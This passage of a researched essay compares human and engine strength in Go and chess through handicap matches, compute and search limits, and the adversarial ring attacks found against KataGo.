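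If Shin had only the 10 percent chance per game that this figure implies for an average professional, he would have won at least two of his three games about 3 percent of the time, so his chance was probably higher. But the online games are a rough comparison, because they involved a different engine, shorter thinking times and no prize money. Uberdude also suspected that FineArt resigned if it hadn't made enough progress by about move 100. If so, it may have resigned some games it could still have won.

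One FineArt game was more serious. In November 2018 Li Qincheng, a Chinese 9-dan professional, won a Tencent tournament and then beat FineArt with two stones. One contributor to the thread believed that White still received the full 7.5 points of komi. If so, Li's advantage was only about 11 or 12 points by the estimates used for Shin's match, which is closer to one extra move than to a normal two-stone handicap.

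Li won by a method that was almost the opposite of Shin's. He got into a large fight early, and Uberdude thought it suited him because his goal was clear. He had to keep White's stones trapped without losing his own, which a strong professional can calculate. FineArt therefore had little chance to use its better judgement of the whole board. Avoiding every fight is usually the safer way to win a handicap game, but it isn't the only way. People tend to assume that an engine has worked out the consequences when it starts a fight or ignores a threat. Yangcheng Evening News pointed out that this assumption affects their confidence and their choice of moves.

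### The GreenSpot test

A test in Seoul on 14 April 2026 used larger handicaps and much less thinking time. According to the organisers' announcement, *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (PR Newswire, 2026), an engine called GreenSpot would play seven games on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, each against a different Korean professional. The players ranked roughly between 313th and 446th in the world, and had five minutes each followed by three 30-second periods. White received no komi. The handicap would go down by one stone whenever the professional won and up by one whenever the engine won.

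In the forum thread *Code Name: BlueSpot*, xela (2026) collected the results:

| Handicap stones | Games | Professional's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Only one order of games fits both these results and the rule. The first professional must have lost with five stones, and the second must have won with six. The next two games went the same way. The last three professionals won with five, won with four and lost with three.

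This kind of adjustment rule tends to keep the handicap near the level where both sides win equally often. The average here was just under five stones, but seven games are too few to locate the break-even point precisely. The players were different each time, and a loss on time at three stones is weak evidence about whether three was enough. The handicap was also still falling when the test ended.

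The difference between about five stones here and two in July doesn't mean that GreenSpot is stronger than KataGo, because Shin is a much better player than the GreenSpot professionals, had far more time and had prepared for one opponent. The organisers also presented GreenSpot as an attempt to go beyond self-play training and account for human mistakes, while KataGo played Shin with its handicap mode turned down. GreenSpot was a test version of BlueSpot. Code Name: BlueSpot's *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (2026) announces the organisers' plans for a similar series against top professionals, which would be a closer comparison with Shin's match.

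Before the GreenSpot test, xela expected a handicap of three or four stones, based on games that the professional Nakane played against KataGo in 2024. This is between Shin's two stones and the average in Seoul. The estimate adds little to the other evidence because it is one observer's reading of the games, without a score.

| Games | Stones | Person's time | Professionals' result |
|---|---|---|---|
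| FineArt on the Fox server | 2 | One minute a move | About 10% wins |
| Li v FineArt, 2018 | 2, possibly with full komi for White | About two hours | Won 1 of 1 |
| Seven professionals v GreenSpot, 2026 | 3 to 6 | 5 minutes + 3 × 30 seconds | Won 4 of 7 |
| Shin v KataGo, 2026 | 2 | 5 hours + 30 seconds a move | Won 2 of 3 |

### Forecasts and older opinions

Before the July match, many people in the Go world said that a single win for Shin would be a success, and one suggestion was that he might need six stones. There was some reason for this pessimism, since Asia Today noted that professionals had lost to KataGo when given three stones, and some when given four. But those players varied in strength and probably had less time and preparation, and one professional's loss with four stones doesn't show that the world's best player needs five. Shin's own forecast, that three stones would favour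 him and an even game would be hopeless, fits the result best.

A contributor to xela's thread recalled that Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, had said that against a god he would be uncertain of the result with two stones, quite sure to win with three, and willing to bet his life on the game with four. Another contributor remembered professionals who claimed they would always win with three or four.

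The GreenSpot results seem to count against the more confident version of this claim, since two professionals lost to an imperfect engine even with five stones. But they were not among the world's best players, and they had only minutes to think. Shin's match is at least consistent with Go Seigen's view that two stones against a perfect player would leave the result open, if KataGo is substituted for the perfect player.

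KataGo's distance from perfect play is uncertain. Morse is fairly confident that it is within one full stone, or about 14 points, and thinks it may be as small as komi, because top engines can barely beat each other. But engines that learned in similar ways could share the same mistakes, so close games between them don't prove that they are close to perfect play. If a perfect player could give KataGo one stone and the handicaps added up, Shin would need about three stones against that player. The handicaps may not add up, because perfect play isn't the same as skill at giving a handicap.

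## Limiting the engine's computing power and thinking time

An engine can also play with all its pieces but less computing power or less time to think. By the best available estimate, Stockfish is about as strong as a top human chess player when it examines somewhat fewer than 100,000 positions per move. A modern desktop can examine that many in a small fraction of a second.

Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, estimated how many positions per move an engine needs to beat people, using more than 110,000 games between engines with fixed limits. No people played in these games, so Meloni used an older engine, Fruit, for comparison. Fruit was rated 2830 on a Swedish list whose scale was based on matches between computers and people. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, and an estimated fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club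 player. Leela was rated above 2200 with a single position per move and around 3000 with 100, so it should break even with a world champion somewhere between 1 and 100 positions.

### What search adds to the first guess

Search can correct a network's first choice when that move allows a strong reply. Even a little search fixes many mistakes, because the right move is usually near the top of the network's ranking. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a Leela network without search on 100,000 chess puzzles. It solved 93.9 percent, and in 71 percent of its failures it ranked the right move second.

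*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared engines with and without search in a tournament. AlphaZero's network was rated 1777 without search and 2470 with 400 visits per move. An older Leela network rose from 2292 to 2858 with search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested a small network with up to much larger amounts of search. The ratings below come from matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits, so they aren't human ratings.

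| Searches per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 41 |

### Smaller gains from each doubling

The rating gain from doubling a chess engine's computing power depends on how much power it already has, though chess programmers often put it at about 70 points. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports matches in which one copy of Stockfish 9 had twice as much time as the other. The extra time was worth 109 points when the copy with less time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The second figure comes from only 100 games and has a margin of error of about 40 points.

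Deeper search helps less and less because it changes the choice of move less often. Stockfish 9 gained 254 rating points when it looked nine half-moves ahead instead of eight, but only 29 when it looked 21 ahead instead of 20. Draws also hide some of the improvement at the highest levels of play.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) tested how losing computing power affects an engine by having Stockfish 8 play a series of matches against copies of itself with half the thinking time. Stockfish 8 started with a rating of 3302 on an engine list, at 22.5 seconds per move on a home computer from the 2000s.

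| Number of halvings | Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 4 | 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 8 | 68,000 | 2802 | 101 |
| 12 | 4,300 | 1903 | 225 |

According to the table, lowering this engine's rating by 500 points, to about 2800, takes eight halvings, which leaves it with 1/256 of its computing power. The 70-point rule gives a close estimate of about seven halvings (500/70). But extrapolating from only the first four halvings, at 24 points each, gives about 21 halvings, which would cut computing power by a factor of more than a million.

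The prediction is harder for current engines. Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on one engine list in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which is 852 points above 2800. If each halving lowers the rating by 70 points, closing that gap takes about 12 halvings, or a 4,600-fold cut. At 45 points per halving, it takes about 19, or a 500,000-fold cut. Both estimates may be too large, since each halving lowers the rating more as the engine gets weaker.

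Engine and human ratings are also on different scales, so an engine rated 2800 might not score 50 percent against a person rated 2800. Stockfish's developers say linking the scales would take at least a handful of human wins and draws. Games against a slowed-down engine could provide those results. They would also show whether a person can exploit the mistakes a shallow search makes, which can't be learned from matches between two copies of Stockfish.

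### Different ways to set the limit

An engine's search can be limited by time, by the number of positions it examines, or by depth, and the type of limit affects some engines more than others. *Experiments* also describes matches between Stockfish 8 and ProDeo, a much weaker engine, in which both looked the same number of half-moves ahead. ProDeo scored 92 percent when the limit was four half-moves and 30 percent when it was twelve. Stockfish skips most lines to look further ahead, so under a low depth limit it still overlooks moves in the lines it skips but can't use the time saved to search deeper.

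Leela looks much stronger than Stockfish when both examine the same number of positions, but it uses far more computation on each position. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Leela would play at a rating of about 3000 on a home computer with a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with half the computing power. Large neural networks might not run on such a machine.

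A time limit, such as KataGo's 20 seconds a move in 2026, also restricts the engine less on a faster computer, while a limit on visits is equally strict on any computer.

### Old computers and phones

Hippke was mainly interested in what he called hardware overhang, when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program. The 2020 post estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. The 2021 post used measurements of Stockfish's own speed instead of general processor benchmarks and moved the date to 1997.

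Even the corrected date is uncertain. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium that ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. In 22.5 seconds it would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 3000, according to the same post. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and the tests didn't reproduce the small memories of old machines. Despite this uncertainty, a better program could have matched the highest human rating on much older home computers. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that the best program on the Swedish list didn't pass that rating until 2006.

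Moving an engine from a desktop to a phone is therefore a small handicap. If a phone runs Stockfish at a tenth of the desktop's speed, that is a little over three halvings. At 70 points per halving, Stockfish loses about 230 points, which is far less than its lead over people.

The engine's thinking time can be cut much more severely. According to Hippke, a four-core desktop from 2020 examines 7.8 million positions a second. At that speed, Stockfish 8 takes 0.009 seconds to examine the 68,000 positions it needs for a rating of about 2800. A person who spends 100 seconds on a move takes about 11,000 times as long.

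### Progress from better programs

Engines improve because computers get faster and programmers write better software. Limiting the hardware offsets only the gains from faster computers. Separating the two effects requires running old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones, an experiment Paul Christiano proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021).

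Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tested Rebel, an engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the size of the gap remained unknown. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Good home processors had become about eight times faster over the same period, and that speedup added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating.

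Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress, based on a gap between the two versions of 631 points in Stockfish's own tests and 379 on an independent list. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they exclude the gain from faster computers. Adding that gain to each gap lowers hardware's share of the total to between 23 and 33 percent. All the games were very short, so the shares could differ at slower time controls.

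Newer engines need less time to play equally well, so a hardware limit that gives a person an even game this year may be too generous to the engine in a few years. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that in very short games, version 14 needs about six times as much time to match version 17. In games with a minute per player, the estimate is 16 times as much, although the listed tests only went up to eight times.

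However, newer programs may have less of an advantage over older ones when the limit is severe. Meloni compared Stockfish 13's neural network with the older, handwritten evaluation. When the search covered very many positions per move, the network needed only a sixteenth as many as the handwritten evaluation to play equally well. Below about 700 positions, the handwritten evaluation was just as good and sometimes better. The break-even limit for a club player might therefore change less from one version to the next than ratings at full speed suggest.

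### Playing without search

The most severe limit is to remove the engine's search. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how strong an engine could be without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15 billion values. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

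The program reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated only 2299, below the 2713 of the Stockfish setting it had learned from, so the 2895 doesn't show that it had become stronger than that setting. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap between its two ratings: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

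The program also had some help from search. When its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans instead of following one through. The researchers had Stockfish evaluate these positions and, if it also rated all five moves as winning, the program played Stockfish's choice. This probably had little effect on how the program reached winning positions, but it helped the program finish the game.

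*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* objected to calling DeepMind's searchless chess network grandmaster-level. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. That is good evidence of its strength in blitz, where people also have little time to search. In a slow game, the person would play better, but the network would play the same moves however long it had.

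Later networks need less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a Leela network that chooses a move after evaluating the position once. It was rated 2347, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network on the same scale, and used a thirtieth of the computation. Miłosz and colleagues then trained this kind of network further through self-play without search. It solved one percentage point more puzzles and played as well as before or slightly better. A version they trained only on puzzles solved even more of them, but its rating fell by about 260 points.

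Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the only reported games with people outside Lichess blitz, which were five wins against a player rated above 2100. Five straight wins are weak evidence that the network is much stronger than the player, because a network that won only 55 percent of its games would win five in a row about one time in twenty.

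### When both sides play fast

Another way to limit the engine is to give both sides less time. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes a 2018 match in which Andrew Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast play, scored 4 points out of 44 against an early Leela network.

| Time per player | Games | Tang's points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2 | 0 |
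| 5 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 4 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 1½ |
| Tang's choice, mostly 15 seconds | 30 | 2½ |

The match doesn't establish that speed hurts the person more than the machine, although Tang's score fell from 19 percent at one minute to 8 percent in the last group. He scored all his points in the fast games and lost all six slower ones. Six games are too few for a comparison. Even if he were as likely to avoid defeat in a slower game as in a fast one, he would lose all six about 30 percent of the time.

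Short time limits can hurt the engine's play too, as Tang's only win shows. In a 15-second game, Leela captured a piece with its queen after less than a tenth of a second of thought, and Tang won the queen with a simple bishop check. The network had given the capture a probability of 90 percent and the bishop check only 10 percent. Lichess estimated that Leela would have detected the problem with a quarter of a second of thought. After winning the queen, Tang had about ten seconds left and needed 50 more moves to checkmate.

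Other games provide better evidence that faster play usually favours the engine. People are thought to play about 500 rating points worse in blitz than in classical chess, where they have roughly 23 times as long per move. That is a loss of about 110 points each time their thinking time is halved. Stockfish 9 lost that much per halving only at the fastest speed in its tests. The comparison mixes human and engine ratings, but it suggests that cutting both players' time by the same proportion helps a person only if the engine has so little time left that it can hardly search.

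### Speed and perception in real-time games

In video games such as StarCraft II, both sides act continuously, so a program can also win by seeing more or acting faster. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, apart from the areas the game hides from every player. Canaan and colleagues explain that the developers changed the program before a live match in January 2019 so that it had to move a camera around the map as a person does. MaNa won that match, but a single result can't show how much the camera mattered.

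Critics complained mostly about how precisely AlphaStar controlled many units at once. DeepMind limited how many actions AlphaStar could take, but such a limit is hard to design. For example, a program allowed 300 actions a minute could save them up and use 100 in the five seconds that decide a battle. Counting actions over a shorter period would prevent this, but the two sides still wouldn't be equal, because a person misses some clicks and a program can make every action useful.

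The same problem came up in Dota 2, a game between teams of five. OpenAI gave its program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but observers still saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. The program received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one.

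Canaan and colleagues argue that no set of conditions can make a contest between a person and a program completely fair. A program that has to play from the pixels on the screen loses one advantage, but it can still measure distances more exactly than a person can. Making it use a robot arm on a real keyboard would go further, though the result would depend partly on the quality of the robot. People have advantages too, such as knowing before they start that dragons are usually dangerous. In board games, seeing the position and making a move matter much less. But people still get tired and nervous, and adding random errors to an engine's play would imitate that poorly. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially a human being, with a human body and life history.

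The argument is aimed at the idea that winning a game proves human-level intelligence, and it works well against that idea. It is less of a problem for measuring a handicap, because a result at 100,000 positions per move still shows how a person did against that engine under that limit, whether or not the limit was fair. The argument does rule out treating one such limit as the point where a person and a machine can do the same amount of thinking.

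## Beating Go engines through a known flaw

A person who knows the right flaw can beat some of the strongest Go engines without extra stones, extra time or a computer partner. The clearest case is a flaw in KataGo that Wang, Gleave and colleagues found with a computer's help and described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and analysis tool since 2019, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

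### Training a program to beat one opponent

The researchers' adversarial policy, or adversary, follows the normal rules and can only place stones or pass. Its advantage is access to KataGo's network. It can run any position through the network and use the output, but it can't use the network's internal weights. The network also stayed fixed, so KataGo couldn't learn from its losses. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this kind of access.

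KataGo learned from games against itself. The adversary learned from games against KataGo, but only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searches, it chooses moves for its own turns in the usual way, but for KataGo's turns it draws a move at random using the probabilities from KataGo's network. This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. The researchers also tried running a full KataGo search at each of these turns. This is more accurate, but they seldom used it because it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo gets.

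The adversary started with random settings and would have lost almost every game against the strongest KataGo. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version, which was playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

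Their first adversary exploited the way a Go game ends, which is when both players pass. People then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo trained on leave most such stones on the board, where they can stop a large territory from counting. KataGo passed when it estimated it was about 134 points ahead, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. The trick failed when KataGo searched just 32 positions per move. The researchers blocked it with a rule against passing early and trained a second adversary against the modified engine. The second adversary found a much more serious flaw, which also exists in the unmodified KataGo.

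Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, a GPU-day being one V100 graphics card running for a day. Training KataGo's network took at least 15,881, so the adversary needed at most about 14 percent as much computing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10 percent. The adversary's network is also smaller, with about 1 million adjustable numbers compared with KataGo's 47 million.

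Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million, a setting that would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

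### The attack on the board

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a player can lose dozens of stones in one move.

The cyclic attack uses this rule against a group in the shape of a ring:

1. The attacker places a few stones in one part of the board, often a square of four. By normal standards they are dead, because KataGo can surround and capture them.
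2. KataGo surrounds them. Its own stones now form a closed ring with the attacker's stones inside.
3. The attacker gradually builds a second, looser ring around the outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, since it is already strong in this area.
4. The attacker closes the gaps. KataGo could still save its ring by capturing the stones inside it or by connecting the ring to another group, but it does neither.
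5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and removes it from the board.

The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for this capture to decide the game. In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

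KataGo's developer, David Wu, has a possible explanation. The network passes information from stone to stone, and around a ring that information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberty more than once. A ring with five liberties could then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed the colour of a single stone to break a ring, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the real situation was almost the same. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play had given the network few examples to learn from.

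Search doesn't reliably correct the mistake because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. To correct it, search has to look ahead almost to the capture. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games were against an early version of the adversary. The final version, which had trained against deeper search, tended to set traps that took more moves to close. In five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

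### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the research team ran on the KGS Go server, where it was the strongest bot at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for his true win rate is about 68 to nearly 100 percent, so he was clearly the favourite despite the small sample.

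He then gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every game. Nine stones is the largest traditional handicap, and a professional who received it would be practically certain to beat any normal opponent, human or computer. Shin Jin-seo, by comparison, needed two stones in his own favour for a close match with KataGo. Pelrine also won without a handicap against KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, each limited to 100,000 visits per move.

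These games also show that a person could transfer the attack to other engines more easily than the adversary could. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, an engine that had beaten four top-30 professionals 20–0. Those rates are low, but even the best people almost never beat such engines in normal play. The adversary's search was based on KataGo's replies, and the other engines kept replying differently. Pelrine had learned a general plan and could adapt it. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt.

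### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

For a month, the researchers let anyone on KGS challenge the adversary. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. The adversary therefore beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

The adversary's moves are good only if the opponent makes KataGo's particular mistake. To build the ring, the adversary gives up most of the board, and a person who sees the danger captures the stones inside. The adversary then has a hopeless position and little general skill to recover with. Searching longer doesn't help, since its results against KataGo stopped improving at 600 visits per move. Its search also predicts the moves KataGo would make, even when the opponent is a person, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of people would help much.

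One of KataGo's earliest networks was less vulnerable than later ones to an early form of the attack. When it was far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under threat. Stronger networks had learned not to make such moves.

### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games to start from positions where the attack was already under way. He picked the positions by hand and added variations in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other forms of the attack.

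By May 2023 this had almost stopped the original attack. The adversary won only 6 percent of its games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when the network searched normally. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 47 percent. It still won by capturing a ring of stones, but in a slightly different place.

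Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this special training. A new ring attack won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. They also found an attack without a ring, called the gift attack (*Beyond the Board*, 2024). KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, which the adversary captures. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed dead. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but a much smaller share with deeper search.

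Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. The new adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. It started from an existing adversary and needed 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

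A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared this kind of training to squeezing a balloon, where the problem moves instead of disappearing. The results largely fit that description, although attacks on KataGo's own later networks became less reliable, and none matched the original attack's 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits.

### Repeated rounds and a different network

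Tseng and colleagues also tried to prepare KataGo for future attacks by training it and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again or reached a limit on computing power. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

Each defence worked well against all the earlier attacks, and KataGo usually won more than 95 percent of games once it had enough search. But the final adversary won 59 percent of games against the last defended engine at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Another adversary, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, trained with only 5 percent of the engine's computing power. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but just 4 percent at 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks harder to find, especially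 ones that work against deep search.

Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences took 282, about one-eighteenth as much. Blocking a known attack takes little compute, so the hard part is finding enough different attacks to train on. A person sees these attacks as one idea and can stop them all after learning to stop one, but KataGo's network seems to learn each variation separately.

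The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and similar engines used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits per move, the engine played at about the level of the best professionals and won two of three games against two professionals.

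The transformer engine had the same flaw. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. On a small test board, the transformer gave White an 80 percent chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 percent. This is weaker evidence about transformers in general than it looks, because the engine had only 563 GPU-days of training. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, a large amount compared with the engine's own training.

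Knowledge was also an advantage in the professional games with this engine. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won his first game by playing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner. Early versions of KataGo had also played it badly, until Wu added many examples of it to the training. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the second game, and lost.

| Engine | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
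|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

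Pelrine tried several of the newer attacks by hand, again without computer help during the games. Against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the ring attack designed for it. The larger ring was easier, and he won on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes his win with the gift attack, but KataGo wasn't searching in that game, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He found the transformer the easiest of these opponents and beat it at 65,536 visits. The defences have therefore hindered people more than they have hindered adversarial programs. Pelrine could beat a defended KataGo occasionally, but these results don't suggest that he could repeat his 14 wins in 15 games.

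### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a later one, so KataGo's current resistance to the attack is unknown. Its networks have changed a great deal since May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing a larger design that month, and in April 2026 it added another large network that it called very strong. The program has since added support for transformers.

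Greater strength alone probably hasn't removed the flaw, because the original attack worked against networks that were already far stronger than people. Switching to transformers might help somewhat. Tseng and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which a mixture of transformer and convolutional network handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional one, but still made mistakes. If Wu has kept the ring positions in KataGo's training, the current networks have also trained on them for years longer than any the researchers tested.

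Wu doesn't describe the problem as solved. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, lists circular groups among the things Go engines still struggle with. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he pointed out that several supposedly different attacks all rely on a ring, and thought the exact variation an adversary finds doesn't mean much. That supports treating the flaw as one general weakness, which a new network could still have even if it resists every published version of the attack. Shin's match in July 2026 adds no evidence, because he didn't use the flaw.

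### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

Some people have concluded from these games that KataGo was never superhuman. Tseng and colleagues cite a discussion of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which argues that strong human players can beat the strongest engines. Pelrine's wins support this claim, especially those in which he gave the engine extra stones.

Whether the claim is right depends on which opponents count. An engine's average strength is how well it scores against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is how well it scores against whichever opponent is most effective against it. Suppose an engine wins every normal game but only 3 percent of games against people who know its flaw, and that one opponent in a hundred knows it. The engine's average score is

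0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 3% = 99.03%

KataGo's worst-case score is 3 percent. The flaw would barely affect a rating based on ordinary games, which is why KataGo could have such a high rating for years without anyone noticing the problem.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test of worst-case strength. They call an engine human-robust if no game contains a point where a person of ordinary skill, without knowing what happens next, could take over and consistently do much better. All the engines they tested fail, because an amateur who took over before the ring was lost would capture the stones inside it. Requiring an engine's worst performance to be better than a person's normal one is reasonable for a system that has to be reliable, but it is much stricter than the usual meaning of "better than people".

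We also don't know whether a champion such as Shin Jin-seo has a comparable weakness, because nobody can play a million training games against a fixed copy of him. But a beginner can learn to stop the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo needed new training data and months of further training, and then lost to a variation of the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine could update itself during a series of games with the same opponent, which would remove part of this difference.

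KataGo was therefore superhuman on average before the attack became known, and it probably still is against anyone who plays normal Go. Its worst-case strength was never superhuman, although people needed a computer to discover this. The undefended KataGo of 2022 wasn't "reliably better than the best people" if those people include ones who have studied its flaws. Against the defended networks, people have won a handful of games and failed in many other attempts, which is too little evidence to say that a person who knows the attack would be the favourite.

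### Chess engines

Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on a top chess engine. Wang and colleagues tested only Go engines, and say these may be unusually vulnerable. Another group's earlier attack, on a copy of AlphaZero, also used Go. It won 90 percent of games when the engine didn't search and 65 percent when the engine searched with 800 visits per move.

Chess engines may be harder to exploit than Go engines. The ring attack needs space, and the original adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines. Tseng and colleagues expect defence to be generally easier in games with fewer possible continuations, and chess has far fewer than Go. A ring can stay in danger for dozens of moves before KataGo's search gets close to the capture, whereas many serious chess mistakes lose material or allow checkmate within a few moves, and Stockfish checks huge numbers of such short sequences.

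But Leela learned chess in much the same way as KataGo learned Go, and its standard networks also misjudged unfamiliar positions, such as those without its bishops. A Go player can lead KataGo into making a ring, but a person can't make Leela start a normal game without its bishops. An attacker would need to find an equally misleading position that Leela would enter in a normal game. Leela's networks are public, so researchers could look for one with the method used against KataGo. KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone found the ring attack, so the lack of a known equivalent in chess is only weak evidence that none exists.

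## Human-computer teams against engines in freestyle chess

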